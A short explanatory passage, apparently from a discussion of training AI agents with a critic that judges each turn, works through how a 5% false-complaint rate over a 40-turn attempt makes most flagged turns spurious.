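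Even a low rate of false complaints adds up over a long attempt. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns and makes one mistake, and a critic judges every turn. If the critic always catches the mistake but wrongly flags 5% of the 39 sound turns, it will make about two false complaints. Only about one in three flagged turns then contains a real fault, so an agent that trains on all of them will mostly practise changing things that were already right.
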